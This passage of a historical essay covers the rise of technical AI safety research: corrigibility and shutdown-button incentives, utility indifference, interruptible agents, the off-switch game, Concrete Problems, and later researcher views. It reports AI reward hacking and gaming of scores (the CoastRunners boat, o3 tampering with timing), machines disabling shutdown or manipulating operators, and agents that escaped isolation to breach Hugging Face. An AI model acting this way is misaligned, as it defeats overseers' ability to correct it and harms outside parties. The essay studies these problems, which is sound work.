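People who disagreed could still sign, because the more explicit principles were conditional. The one on superintelligence gives a rule for developing it, which signers could accept without believing that anyone can. The one on catastrophe depends on expected impact, the probability of a disaster multiplied by how bad it would be. With 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 would expect 750 million deaths, and one who put it at 1 in 10 million would expect 750. Both could endorse the principle despite the millionfold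 difference between their estimates.

LeCun signed six months after arguing that machines would have no reason to want power. Hassabis, Sutskever, Russell and Yoshua Bengio also signed, and over a thousand AI and robotics researchers eventually did. By signing, they publicly accepted that existential risk from AI was a proper subject for planning, which signing the 2015 letter had not required. They could still consistently argue that the risk was remote, but not dismiss the subject as absurd.

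Signing the principles did not oblige anyone to do safety research, delay a project or submit to an inspection. One principle was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but it did not specify what safety measures were required or who would check them. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had gone further, matching levels of physical containment to the danger of different experiments. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on their work and made compliance a condition of its grants. In 2017 the AI researchers had no comparable list of dangerous experiments, and much of the leading work was in companies that did not need government grants.

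## Safety becomes a technical research subject, 2014–2016

The Puerto Rico letter called for research on keeping AI systems beneficial, but researchers who wanted to help needed problems small enough to solve and publish results on. In 1970, Good had asked for work on safeguards but had not proposed any problems of that kind. Between 2014 and 2016, fifteen people described many such problems in six papers.

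### MIRI's list of problems

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's research agenda. The agenda covered how to build a machine that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify goals that are good for people, and how to make sure the machine helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

They chose problems that researchers could start on immediately and few people were studying. They left out program verification, which the 2009 AAAI panel had recommended, because many computer scientists already worked on it. They also avoided problems that people could safely leave to a future AI. An AI with poor vision could still be trusted to do research on computer vision, but an AI with reason to deceive its programmers shouldn't be trusted to research how to prevent deception.

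Most of the agenda was theory, which Soares and Fallenstein defended with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because chess moves, unlike the steps in a calculation, don't follow necessarily from the ones before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end and working backwards. No computer is fast enough to do this, but programmers can use the description to see what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence before anyone built it. They conceded that practice often comes before theory. This happened with deep learning, where engineers built very capable systems without anything like Shannon's account of what those systems do.

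One of the problems concerned Good's chain of machines that each design a better successor. A machine cannot work out everything its successor will do, because if it could, the successor would be no cleverer. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. A machine that relied on formal proof could not justify that trust by showing that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system above a certain strength cannot prove its own consistency. Real machines will probably rely on probabilities instead of proofs. Soares and Fallenstein expected this, but replied that similar obstacles had turned up in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

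In their call to arms, Weld and Etzioni had feared that society would reject autonomous programs unless researchers made them safe. Soares and Fallenstein ended with the opposite concern, that society would accept unsafe ones.

### Why a reward for shutting down is not enough

The agenda's most accessible problem was how to build a machine that accepts correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a machine corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They reduced this to a machine with a shutdown button and asked for five things:

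1. The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does nothing to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does nothing to get the button pressed.
4. Any machines it builds obey the button too.
5. Apart from this, it does its normal job.

The simplest idea is to reward the machine for shutting down. Suppose that its job is worth *V*, that shutting down earns *R*, and that there is a 20 percent chance that the operators will press the button. Suppose also that, at a cost of 5, the machine can either disable the button or provoke the operators into pressing it, and that both always work. Its options are then worth

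- leaving the button alone: 0.8*V* + 0.2*R*
- disabling it: *V* − 5
- provoking the operators: *R* − 5

The machine does better to disable the button than to leave it alone if *R* is less than *V* − 25, and better to provoke the operators if *R* is more than *V* + 6.25. If the job is worth 100, any reward between 75 and 106.25 is safe. But the value of the job will change as the machine works. With a reward of 100, the machine will disable the button if that value rises to 200 and provoke the operators if it falls to 20. The safe range also shrinks as manipulation gets easier. If manipulation lowers the machine's utility by 1 instead of 5, the reward has to be between *V* − 5 and *V* + 1.25.

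A reward that is too high may be the more dangerous mistake. If the machine cannot reach the button itself, it may do something harmful to frighten people into pressing it.

Soares and colleagues also rejected penalties for deception and for blocking the button. A machine with the wrong goal would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways to mislead them that the definition of "deception" did not cover. They compared adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The comparison is fair if the machine is much better at finding loopholes than the programmers are at closing them, but penalties may work reasonably well on weaker machines.

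### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a reward that adjusts itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the machine's score after someone presses the button is its score for shutting down plus a correction *f*, where

*f* = expected score if nobody presses the button − expected score for shutting down if somebody does.

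If the machine's expected utility is 100 from doing its job and 10 from shutting down, *f* is 90, and adding it to the shutdown value makes the two equal. If the expected utility of the job rises to 200, *f* rises to 190. Soares and colleagues proved that such a machine will not give up any utility, however little, to change the chance that someone presses the button.

The same proof shows why the method fails the fourth condition. Suppose the machine writes software for heavy construction equipment. Making the equipment obey the button takes slightly more effort, so the machine will not do it. It loses nothing by leaving the equipment out of control after a shutdown, because *f* rises by as much as the score for shutting down falls. Armstrong's own version avoided this problem, but it made the machine act as if it held false beliefs, and so take bad gambles.

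The correction can also fail in a stranger way, by rewarding the machine for arranging its own shutdown when it is unlucky. Suppose the machine scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score when the button is not pressed is 10. The correction gives the machine the same 10 when the arm presses the button, so building the arm looks twice as good as watching. This is harmless with a coin, but a machine that reasoned this way could gamble wildly and have itself shut down whenever it lost.

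Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the problem involving luck, but they found the one involving successors harder. They added that "shutting down" is hard to define for a machine halfway through constructing a building. They acknowledged that the paper offered no solution. Unlike Good's story about the power switch, however, it stated conditions that a solution must meet and proved that one proposal broke some of them, so other researchers could check the proof or try another proposal. Some are still trying, and Nayebi (2026) restated the same five conditions at an AAAI workshop that January.

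### Interrupting a machine that learns

*Corrigibility* assumes a machine that already has a model of what the button does. A different problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong addressed this problem in a 2016 paper at a leading conference on reasoning under uncertainty.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong described a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, so it should learn to work outside. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. Nobody intended this, and the reward is correct, but the robot treats the person's interruptions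 as part of the job. A robot that could reach its own off switch might learn to disable it for the same reason.

Whether this happens depends on how the program learns. A common method called Q-learning keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it updates the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

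Here *r* is the reward just received and *s*′ is the new situation. The number α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The "max" takes the value of the best action available in the new situation, whatever the program does next. A similar method called Sarsa uses the value of the action the program actually takes.

Suppose the operator interrupts the robot by taking over its controls and driving it back inside. If we ignore γ, Q-learning values going outside at 1, because the best action there is to carry a box. Sarsa averages the trips on which the robot carried a box with those on which the operator drove it back, and gets 0.5. The Q-learning robot therefore keeps going out, while the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong proved that interruptions do not bias Q-learning in the long run, but the proof needs strong assumptions. The program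 must face a finite number of situations, be able to get from any of them to any other, and keep trying every action in each. They also repaired Sarsa by having it learn from the action it would have chosen if nobody had interrupted.

Orseau and Armstrong had shown how to stop a program from learning to avoid a button that interrupts it. Newspapers described the result as Google's "big red button", which missed the point, since the button itself is easy to add. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, described their work as the part of corrigibility that appears in machine learning, and MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) placed it under error-tolerant design, a heading in MIRI's agenda.

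The proofs require the button to fail sometimes, because a program that people always interrupt in the same situation never learns what would have happened next. In one of the schedules Orseau and Armstrong used, the chance that the button works after *t* steps is 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1). With natural logarithms, it still fails about 7 percent of the time after a million steps. They left open whether the chance of it working could rise faster.

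Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version for an ideal learner that could handle any predictable environment that a computer can simulate. They offered this as a counterexample to a worry they attributed to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent machine may resist being shut down. It is a valid counterexample because it shows that great ability alone does not make a machine resist. But the ideal learner ignores interruptions only because its designers built it to plan as though there would be no more of them. The result does not apply to a machine that knows about the button and includes it in its plans. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether their approach would work for "policy search", a family of methods that adjust a program's behaviour directly without estimating the value of each action. AI companies later used methods from that family to train language models.

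### Learning what people want

Both papers took the machine's goal as fixed and covered ways to stop it from resisting correction. Russell's group at Berkeley tried to design a goal that would give the machine a reason to accept correction. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what reward that person is pursuing. Russell had proposed this in 1998 and developed it with Andrew Ng in 2000.

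Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two faults in using standard inverse reinforcement learning to give a robot its goals. First, the robot can adopt a person's goals as its own, so a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might try to get coffee for itself instead of learning that the person wants it. Second, the method assumes that the person is doing the task as efficiently as possible, but that is often a poor way to teach it.

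Their alternative is a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. Both therefore do best when the human teaches the robot what the human wants and the robot tries to learn it.

They illustrated this with an example in which a woman and a robot make paperclips and staples. The woman values each paperclip at *w* and each staple at 1 − *w*, and the robot initially considers every value of *w* from 0 to 1 equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Her true *w* is 0.52, so she only slightly prefers paperclips.

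- If she works efficiently, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot learns only that *w* is above 0.5, guesses 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips. They are worth 90 × 0.52 = 46.8 to her.
- If she makes one of each, her own work is worth 1. A robot that expects a lesson infers that she likes both about equally, and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The person teaching the robot gives up 0.04 in reward to gain 3.2. The example shows why a robot should treat people's actions as communication, but it works only if the robot knows that she is teaching. The example is also very small, and a single number can't capture real preferences. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger games of this kind but described the real world as still far out of reach.

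### The off-switch game

The same four researchers then applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). LeCun had said in a 2015 interview that a machine would have no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody built in a survival instinct, and Omohundro had argued the opposite. The paper reduced this dispute to a simple game. A robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. Being off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it does not know whether she would like the action.

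Suppose that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. The robot's options are then worth

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to her: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot leaves the off switch alone because the human's decision about whether to use it gives the robot new information. A robot that treated a shutdown as a random event, such as a lightning strike, would not have this reason to leave the switch alone. This approach improves on utility indifference, which at best makes a machine indifferent to whether it stays on.

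People do make mistakes, however. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever kind of action it is, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This falls below 2 when *e* is above 0.4, and the robot then does better to ignore her. (A constant error rate keeps the arithmetic simple. In the paper, the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.) The threshold depends on how sure the robot already is:

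| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to someone who never errs | Deferring stops paying above an error rate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In each row, the robot defers only while the person's error rate is lower than its own doubt about the action. People would sometimes want a robot not to defer. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the same rule makes a robot less likely to accept correction as it grows more confident. Designers cannot avoid this by making the robot permanently unsure, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that the robot should be exactly as uncertain as the evidence supports.

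A robot that is confident and wrong is a harder problem. Soares and colleagues had already described one in *Corrigibility*. Its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. It studies whether opiates or stimulants work better and resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. The robot is uncertain only about which drug to use. Every goal it considers possible is a version of the wrong one, so it concludes that anyone who tries to switch it off is making a mistake. The off-switch game assumes that the robot gives some probability to the right goal, which is the assumption designers would find hardest to guarantee.

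Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted another limit. In their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. A robot that could learn this in some other way might disable the switch first, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and described the original assumptions about both as typically unrealistic. The game therefore does not prove that an uncertain machine will be safe, but it does show that LeCun and Omohundro could both be right about different machines. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to disable the switch unless the person never errs, while one that knows it may have misunderstood its goal often has no such reason.

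### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In June 2016, six researchers released a much more practical list of five research problems. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers accidents, meaning unintended harm caused by poor design. The researchers wanted problems that people could run experiments on straight away, and they illustrated all five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

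| Problem | What the robot might do | One proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is quicker | Penalise changes that would not have happened if the robot had done nothing |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Leave deliberate loopholes as "trip wires" to reveal cheating |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone, because asking about every object takes too long | Combine a few careful human ratings with cheap signals that predict them |
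| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket | Practise in simulation, or only where a trusted program can recover |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office, or wash a pet with soap | Teach it to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help |

The remedies were only starting points, and Amodei and colleagues described how several could fail. Penalising side effects requires a definition of "doing nothing", but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it. They also considered penalising a robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. One standard measure of influence counts how many different outcomes the robot can choose between, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes scores no higher than a light switch.

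"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was probably most original in its treatment of reward hacking. People had long known that programs find loopholes. In an experiment published in 2002, for example, an automated search for an electronic oscillator instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Amodei and colleagues argued that such loopholes have common causes beyond individual designers' mistakes. A robot can observe its success only through imperfect sensors. A measure that normally tracks success may stop doing so once a program optimizes it heavily. A cleaning robot that earns points for the bleach it uses may pour bleach down the drain. A capable enough program may also change the stored score, as Omohundro had warned. If the causes are general, researchers can study them without waiting for each new loophole to appear.

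*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed experiments that a student could run, such as teaching a program to balance a pole when it sees its reward on only 10 percent of its attempts. It also suggested overseeing a program by training a second one to predict how people would rate the first one's behaviour. Christiano, Amodei and four others did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. AI companies later used the same basic method to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody could do useful safety work before advanced systems existed, though the method also made those systems much easier to sell.

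*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases to find aspects that the technical definitions had missed. This is a reasonable test, because the imaginary office in the original example leaves out the employer who chose the robot and any tenant who objects to it. Kate Crawford had made a similar complaint about the wider debate the month *Concrete Problems* came out.

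### How much the papers said about extinction

| Work | Authors' employers | Where it appeared | Closest reference to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, research agenda | MIRI | MIRI technical report | Machines smarter than people could cause "catastrophic damage" |
| Soares and colleagues, corrigibility | MIRI, Oxford | Workshop at AAAI's 2015 conference | Machines beyond human level might resist attempts to switch them off |
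| Orseau and Armstrong, interruption | Google DeepMind, Oxford, MIRI | Conference on Uncertainty in AI, 2016 | A brief passage on superintelligent machines resisting shutdown |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, cooperative learning | Berkeley | NIPS, 2016 | The future of AI "and its relationship to humanity" |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, off-switch game | Berkeley, OpenAI | IJCAI, 2017 | Turing's 1951 remark that machines might outthink people |
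| Amodei and colleagues, five problems | Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford, Berkeley | Online preprint | "Extreme scenarios" involving superintelligence, which the authors set aside |

Most of these papers do not mention the fear of human extinction. Amodei and colleagues deliberately left it out because they thought that discussing extreme scenarios could lead to needless speculation. They cited Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom as one example of this criticism. But they also wrote that the risk of larger accidents was hard to gauge and that it was prudent to prepare.

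Technical safety research was closer to the existential risk community in its funding than in its vocabulary. A grant from the Future of Life Institute's first round supported Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems*. The institute and Open Philanthropy also helped fund the off-switch paper.

### The boat that won on points

OpenAI published a real example of reward hacking in December 2016. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, Amodei, who had by then moved to OpenAI, and Jack Clark described a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the points as the reward, assuming that a program that scored well would also race well.

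The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and keep hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way round the course. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

Like Wiener's war machine, the boat won "on points", but it harmed nobody and the researchers could see the mistake on the screen. The example shows that a program can find a bad strategy nobody wrote, even when its designers chose the reward in good faith. It doesn't prove anything about superintelligence.

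### The same problems in language models

Reward hacking became a practical problem once companies began training language models to complete long tasks. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. When METR asked it to make a program run faster, for example, o3 tampered with the timing so that the program always appeared fast. On a larger set of general software tasks, it cheated in less than 1 percent of attempts. METR suggested that the rates differed partly because the model could see how the research tasks would be scored.

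The largest case so far came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and published its findings that August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

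Three of the five problems that *Concrete Problems* listed in 2016 appear in this one incident. The agents apparently focused on the mechanism that produced their score, as in reward hacking. The break-in harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test, a far worse side effect than the broken vase in the paper's example. Oversight also failed to scale, since a person spending one minute on each message and file would have needed nearly 1,200 hours to review them all. Distributional shift, another of the five, had already been observed by 2016. *Concrete Problems* reported first-hand observations of speech recognisers making confident mistakes on noisy recordings.

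The formal work fits language models less well. Soares and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues all described machines with an explicit goal or reward that a designer could write down and adjust. A language model has no line of code where a programmer could insert the correction *f*. It picks up its tendencies from human writing and later training, and gets most of its instructions in ordinary sentences. The results of the 2025 shutdown experiments depended heavily on the relative priority the instructions gave to the task and the shutdown, which none of the formal models could represent. *Concrete Problems* mentioned language models once, as programs that might produce offensive text.

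Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that what a model is told about cheating can change what it learns from it. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear. In the theory of 2016, by contrast, a reward has the same effect whatever the model is told about it.

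Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also assumed that the main difficulty was the robot's ignorance of what people want. But when METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its hacks was what the user had intended, it answered no every time. Soares and Fallenstein had already argued in 2014 that a machine can understand an intention without acting on it, a point Rob Bensinger later put to Ernest Davis. They compared this to people who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but keep using contraception.

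## Why some researchers engaged and others did not

By the end of 2016, researchers who had heard the same arguments and seen the same technical progress still disagreed about whether existential risk deserved their time. Participants and scholars have proposed at least seven explanations. Several may apply to the same researcher, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
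|---|---|
| Faster progress in machine learning | Opinions shift soon after striking results |
| Memory of hype and AI winters | People who lived through funding cuts are more dismissive |
| Arguments came from outsiders | The same argument gets a better hearing from a respected researcher |
| Famous people endorsed them | Researchers respond in public, whether or not they agree |
| New money | Engagement follows the grants |
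| Publishable problems | Technical work grows without a matching rise in fear of extinction |
| Concern for present harms | People who study bias or surveillance resist, whatever they expect of future machines |

Nobody asked the same researchers the same questions in both 2009 and 2016, so the best test is to follow a few people who spoke publicly over many years, though they are not a random sample.

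### When machines began to see

Bart Selman, who co-chaired the 2009 panel, recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". About five years later, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. The slides are undated, but they have the same title as the session in which he spoke at Puerto Rico in January 2015.

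Selman said the main reason was that machine perception had finally started to work. For fifty years, researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning that assumed the program would be given a description of its surroundings. In practice, robots could hardly see or hear. Selman's example was Stanley, Stanford's self-driving car of 2005, which he said drove around "blind". Once programs could recognise objects and speech, all the older methods could use that information. This explains why a result in image recognition could impress someone like Selman, who worked on reasoning and search.

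Selman also mentioned company money, large engineering teams, and the computing power and data that had revived neural networks. He noted that researchers had not predicted the revival and that many had given up on neural networks. One unknown was common sense, which he illustrated with an example from Oren Etzioni: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." People know at once that the table was made of Styrofoam, but programs of the time could not reliably tell.

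Selman's account is good evidence about his own reasons but weaker evidence about other people's, because he did not measure the "good fraction" and had helped to organise the conference. Burden et al. give a similar explanation but credit the publicity around Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as well as deep learning, with drawing talent and funding into safety research. The two came within two years of each other, so the timing shows only a correlation. Burden et al. also write from inside the field and describe its growth from speculation into a rigorous discipline, which does not easily account for researchers who understood the arguments and rejected them.

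### Five members of the 2009 panel

Selman remained concerned about existential risks. In an undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Bart Selman*, he says that researchers cannot fully foresee where AI is going and should devote resources to guarding against these risks. He also discussed them at length in the institute's *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Other panel members responded differently.

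| Panel member | 2014 to 2016 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Horvitz | Asked what research could reduce the danger from superintelligence, but doubted an intelligence explosion | 2025: said regulation can help the field advance, and worried about misuse in persuasion and biology |
| Bart Selman | Saw more researchers expecting human-level AI, and wanted built-in safeguards | Undated: wants research to guard against existential risks |
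| Thomas Dietterich | Doubted an intelligence explosion, but wanted work on errors and literal-mindedness | 2019: argued that high-risk uses of AI need highly reliable human organisations around them |
| Oren Etzioni | Denied that experts saw superintelligence as a threat | 2023: called "hypothetical" a polite word for talk of existential risk |
| Andrew Ng | Compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars | 2023: accused large companies of stoking fear of extinction to burden open-source rivals |

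The later statements come from different years and address different questions, so they show only roughly how the researchers' views changed. Selman moved furthest towards concern about existential risk. Horvitz and Dietterich took up the control and reliability of AI without endorsing the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Etzioni and Ng stayed dismissive.

Faster progress cannot fully explain the difference, since all five saw it. Ng had led large deep learning projects at Google and Baidu, so he was closer to this progress than Selman was. By 2019, programs were answering about 90 percent of a standard set of questions like the one about the Styrofoam table, but Etzioni was no more worried in 2023.

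Memory of the AI winters does not explain the difference any better. Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and Etzioni all trained in the 1980s, around the time of the second winter, but ended up with different views. Ng trained later and was among the most dismissive. The 2016 survey found no link between seniority and forecasts, but this is weak evidence either way because few respondents had been in the field long enough to remember a winter.

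Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, considered a related explanation based on self-interest. His *October Newsletter* summarised his paper on how people might deliberately spread doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation or protect research funding, much as tobacco companies had promoted doubt about the link between smoking and cancer. In 2018 Baum saw only hints of this in AI, including some academics who played down hype to protect the field's reputation. He expected that motive to weaken during a boom, when AI researchers did not have to defend their funding.

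Baum's paper describes a possible cause but does not show that it influenced anyone in particular. He had received one of the Future of Life Institute's first grants, and he looked for ulterior motives only among sceptics. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the opposite accusation, that talk of superintelligence serves political purposes by drawing governments' attention to speculative systems. Ng's complaint about large companies is similar. Both sides may be right about some people, but people can sincerely hold opinions that benefit them.

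### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. They make a useful comparison because they had similar expertise and saw the same results.

In 2015 Hinton told the *New Yorker* that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, but he already doubted that people could control it, because less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he had thought such machines were at least 30 to 50 years away but no longer believed this. He had also come to think that digital networks might learn better than brains, partly because many copies can share what each one learns. Hinton therefore changed his mind mainly about how capable AI could become and how soon, rather than about whether people could control it.

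His latest warnings are much more urgent. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in 2026 he gave Congress "maybe a year" to act, and has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. He has also signed a petition to halt the development of superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

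Bengio was more dismissive at first. David Krueger, who joined his Montreal laboratory as a master's student in 2013 and was already worried about extinction, recalls him saying that people were reading too much science fiction. After Bostrom's book came out, members of the laboratory argued about the subject in an email thread with 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. In conversation, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Krueger remembers him softening fairly soon and coming to think that a few people should probably work on the problem, but that other problems were more pressing.

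Bengio became a prominent advocate in 2023, after ChatGPT led him to cut his forecast for human-level AI from decades or longer to between 5 and 20 years. He also wrote that it had been hard to accept that his own work might be harmful, which suggests he had a motive for ignoring the argument regardless of its quality. Krueger suspected that deep learning's other leaders, whose neglected ideas were finally succeeding, had the same motive.

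In October 2025, Fortune quoted Bengio as saying that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. He had by then founded LawZero, a non-profit with $30 million to build AI that does not act on goals of its own and can help keep other systems safe. The 1 percent argument cannot have changed his mind, because he could have made it just as well in 2014. The new forecast is a more likely cause, since it moved the problem from later generations to his own.

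LeCun did not change his mind. Field cites him as putting the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero. In 2023 he repeated his 2016 argument that people who feared a takeover were projecting human nature onto machines. According to a September 2026 article in the French magazine Alliancy, he does not consider large language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. The systems that alarmed Hinton and Bengio therefore gave him much less reason to shorten his forecast.

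These three cases suggest that progress matters when a researcher believes it leads to human-level AI. Field's survey weakly supports this. Respondents who thought existing methods could produce machines better than the best human scientists were less likely to say that such machines were too far away to worry about (a correlation of −0.31). But LeCun also rejects the claim that machines would want power, so he might not have worried even if he had expected human-level AI sooner.

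In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' forecast for human-level AI barely moved until ChatGPT came out, although language models had already improved greatly. Even allowing for the change in the sample, being able to talk to a system may have persuaded researchers more than years of rising test scores did.

### Whether the messenger mattered

Krueger recalls that many young deep learning researchers dismissed Stuart Russell, a textbook author who supported the argument, as a specialist in old-fashioned AI. Researchers may have ignored the argument because it came from outsiders, and apparently even a prominent AI researcher could be seen as an outsider if he worked outside the part of the field that was succeeding.

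In Krueger's experience, press coverage of Bostrom's book annoyed nearly all AI researchers, and many discussed the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves. This fits the prediction that famous endorsers would lead researchers to respond but not to agree. It also fits much of the public dispute of 2014 to 2016, in which researchers such as Rodney Brooks and Etzioni wrote that the danger was exaggerated.

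Krueger's memoir is useful because few people recorded what researchers said in private, and he quotes an email he wrote at the time. But he mostly describes one laboratory and the conferences he attended, and he wrote about ten years later. He also spent those years trying to persuade his colleagues, and he initiated the 2023 statement in which Hinton, Bengio and others said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He may well remember weak objections better than strong ones.

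In a small related experiment, Field randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings: an excerpt from Russell, from Bill Joy's essay, or from a dramatic forecast by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but no reading clearly changed their beliefs.

Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each reading. In a simple comparison between groups of that size, a difference smaller than about 0.7 points on the five-point scale would usually not be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. The excerpts also made different arguments, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of Russell's name from the effect of what he wrote. A better test would put different names on the same passage.

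### Whether sceptics knew the argument

The least concerned experts in Field's survey knew the least about safety concepts, so he suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. His data support this only modestly.

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. The correlation was somewhat stronger for the belief that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (−0.30), which makes sense because instrumental convergence is partly an argument about whether an AI can be turned off. Familiarity had almost no relation to whether respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (0.09).

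The belief that researchers should be concerned was also compatible with scepticism. Seventy-seven percent agreed that they should be, and 43 percent agreed that people overstate the risks, so at least 20 percent agreed with both.

These correlations also do not show that learning the concepts would make anyone more worried. People who reject astrology usually know few of its technical terms, but learning the terms would not change their minds. A fellowship in AI safety funded Field's work, and its fellows made up most of the safety researchers in his sample. He describes unfamiliarity with safety concepts as a gap in "literacy", which assumes that the concepts are sound. Sceptics could reply that they chose not to study a literature they had good reason to doubt.

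### Money and publishable work

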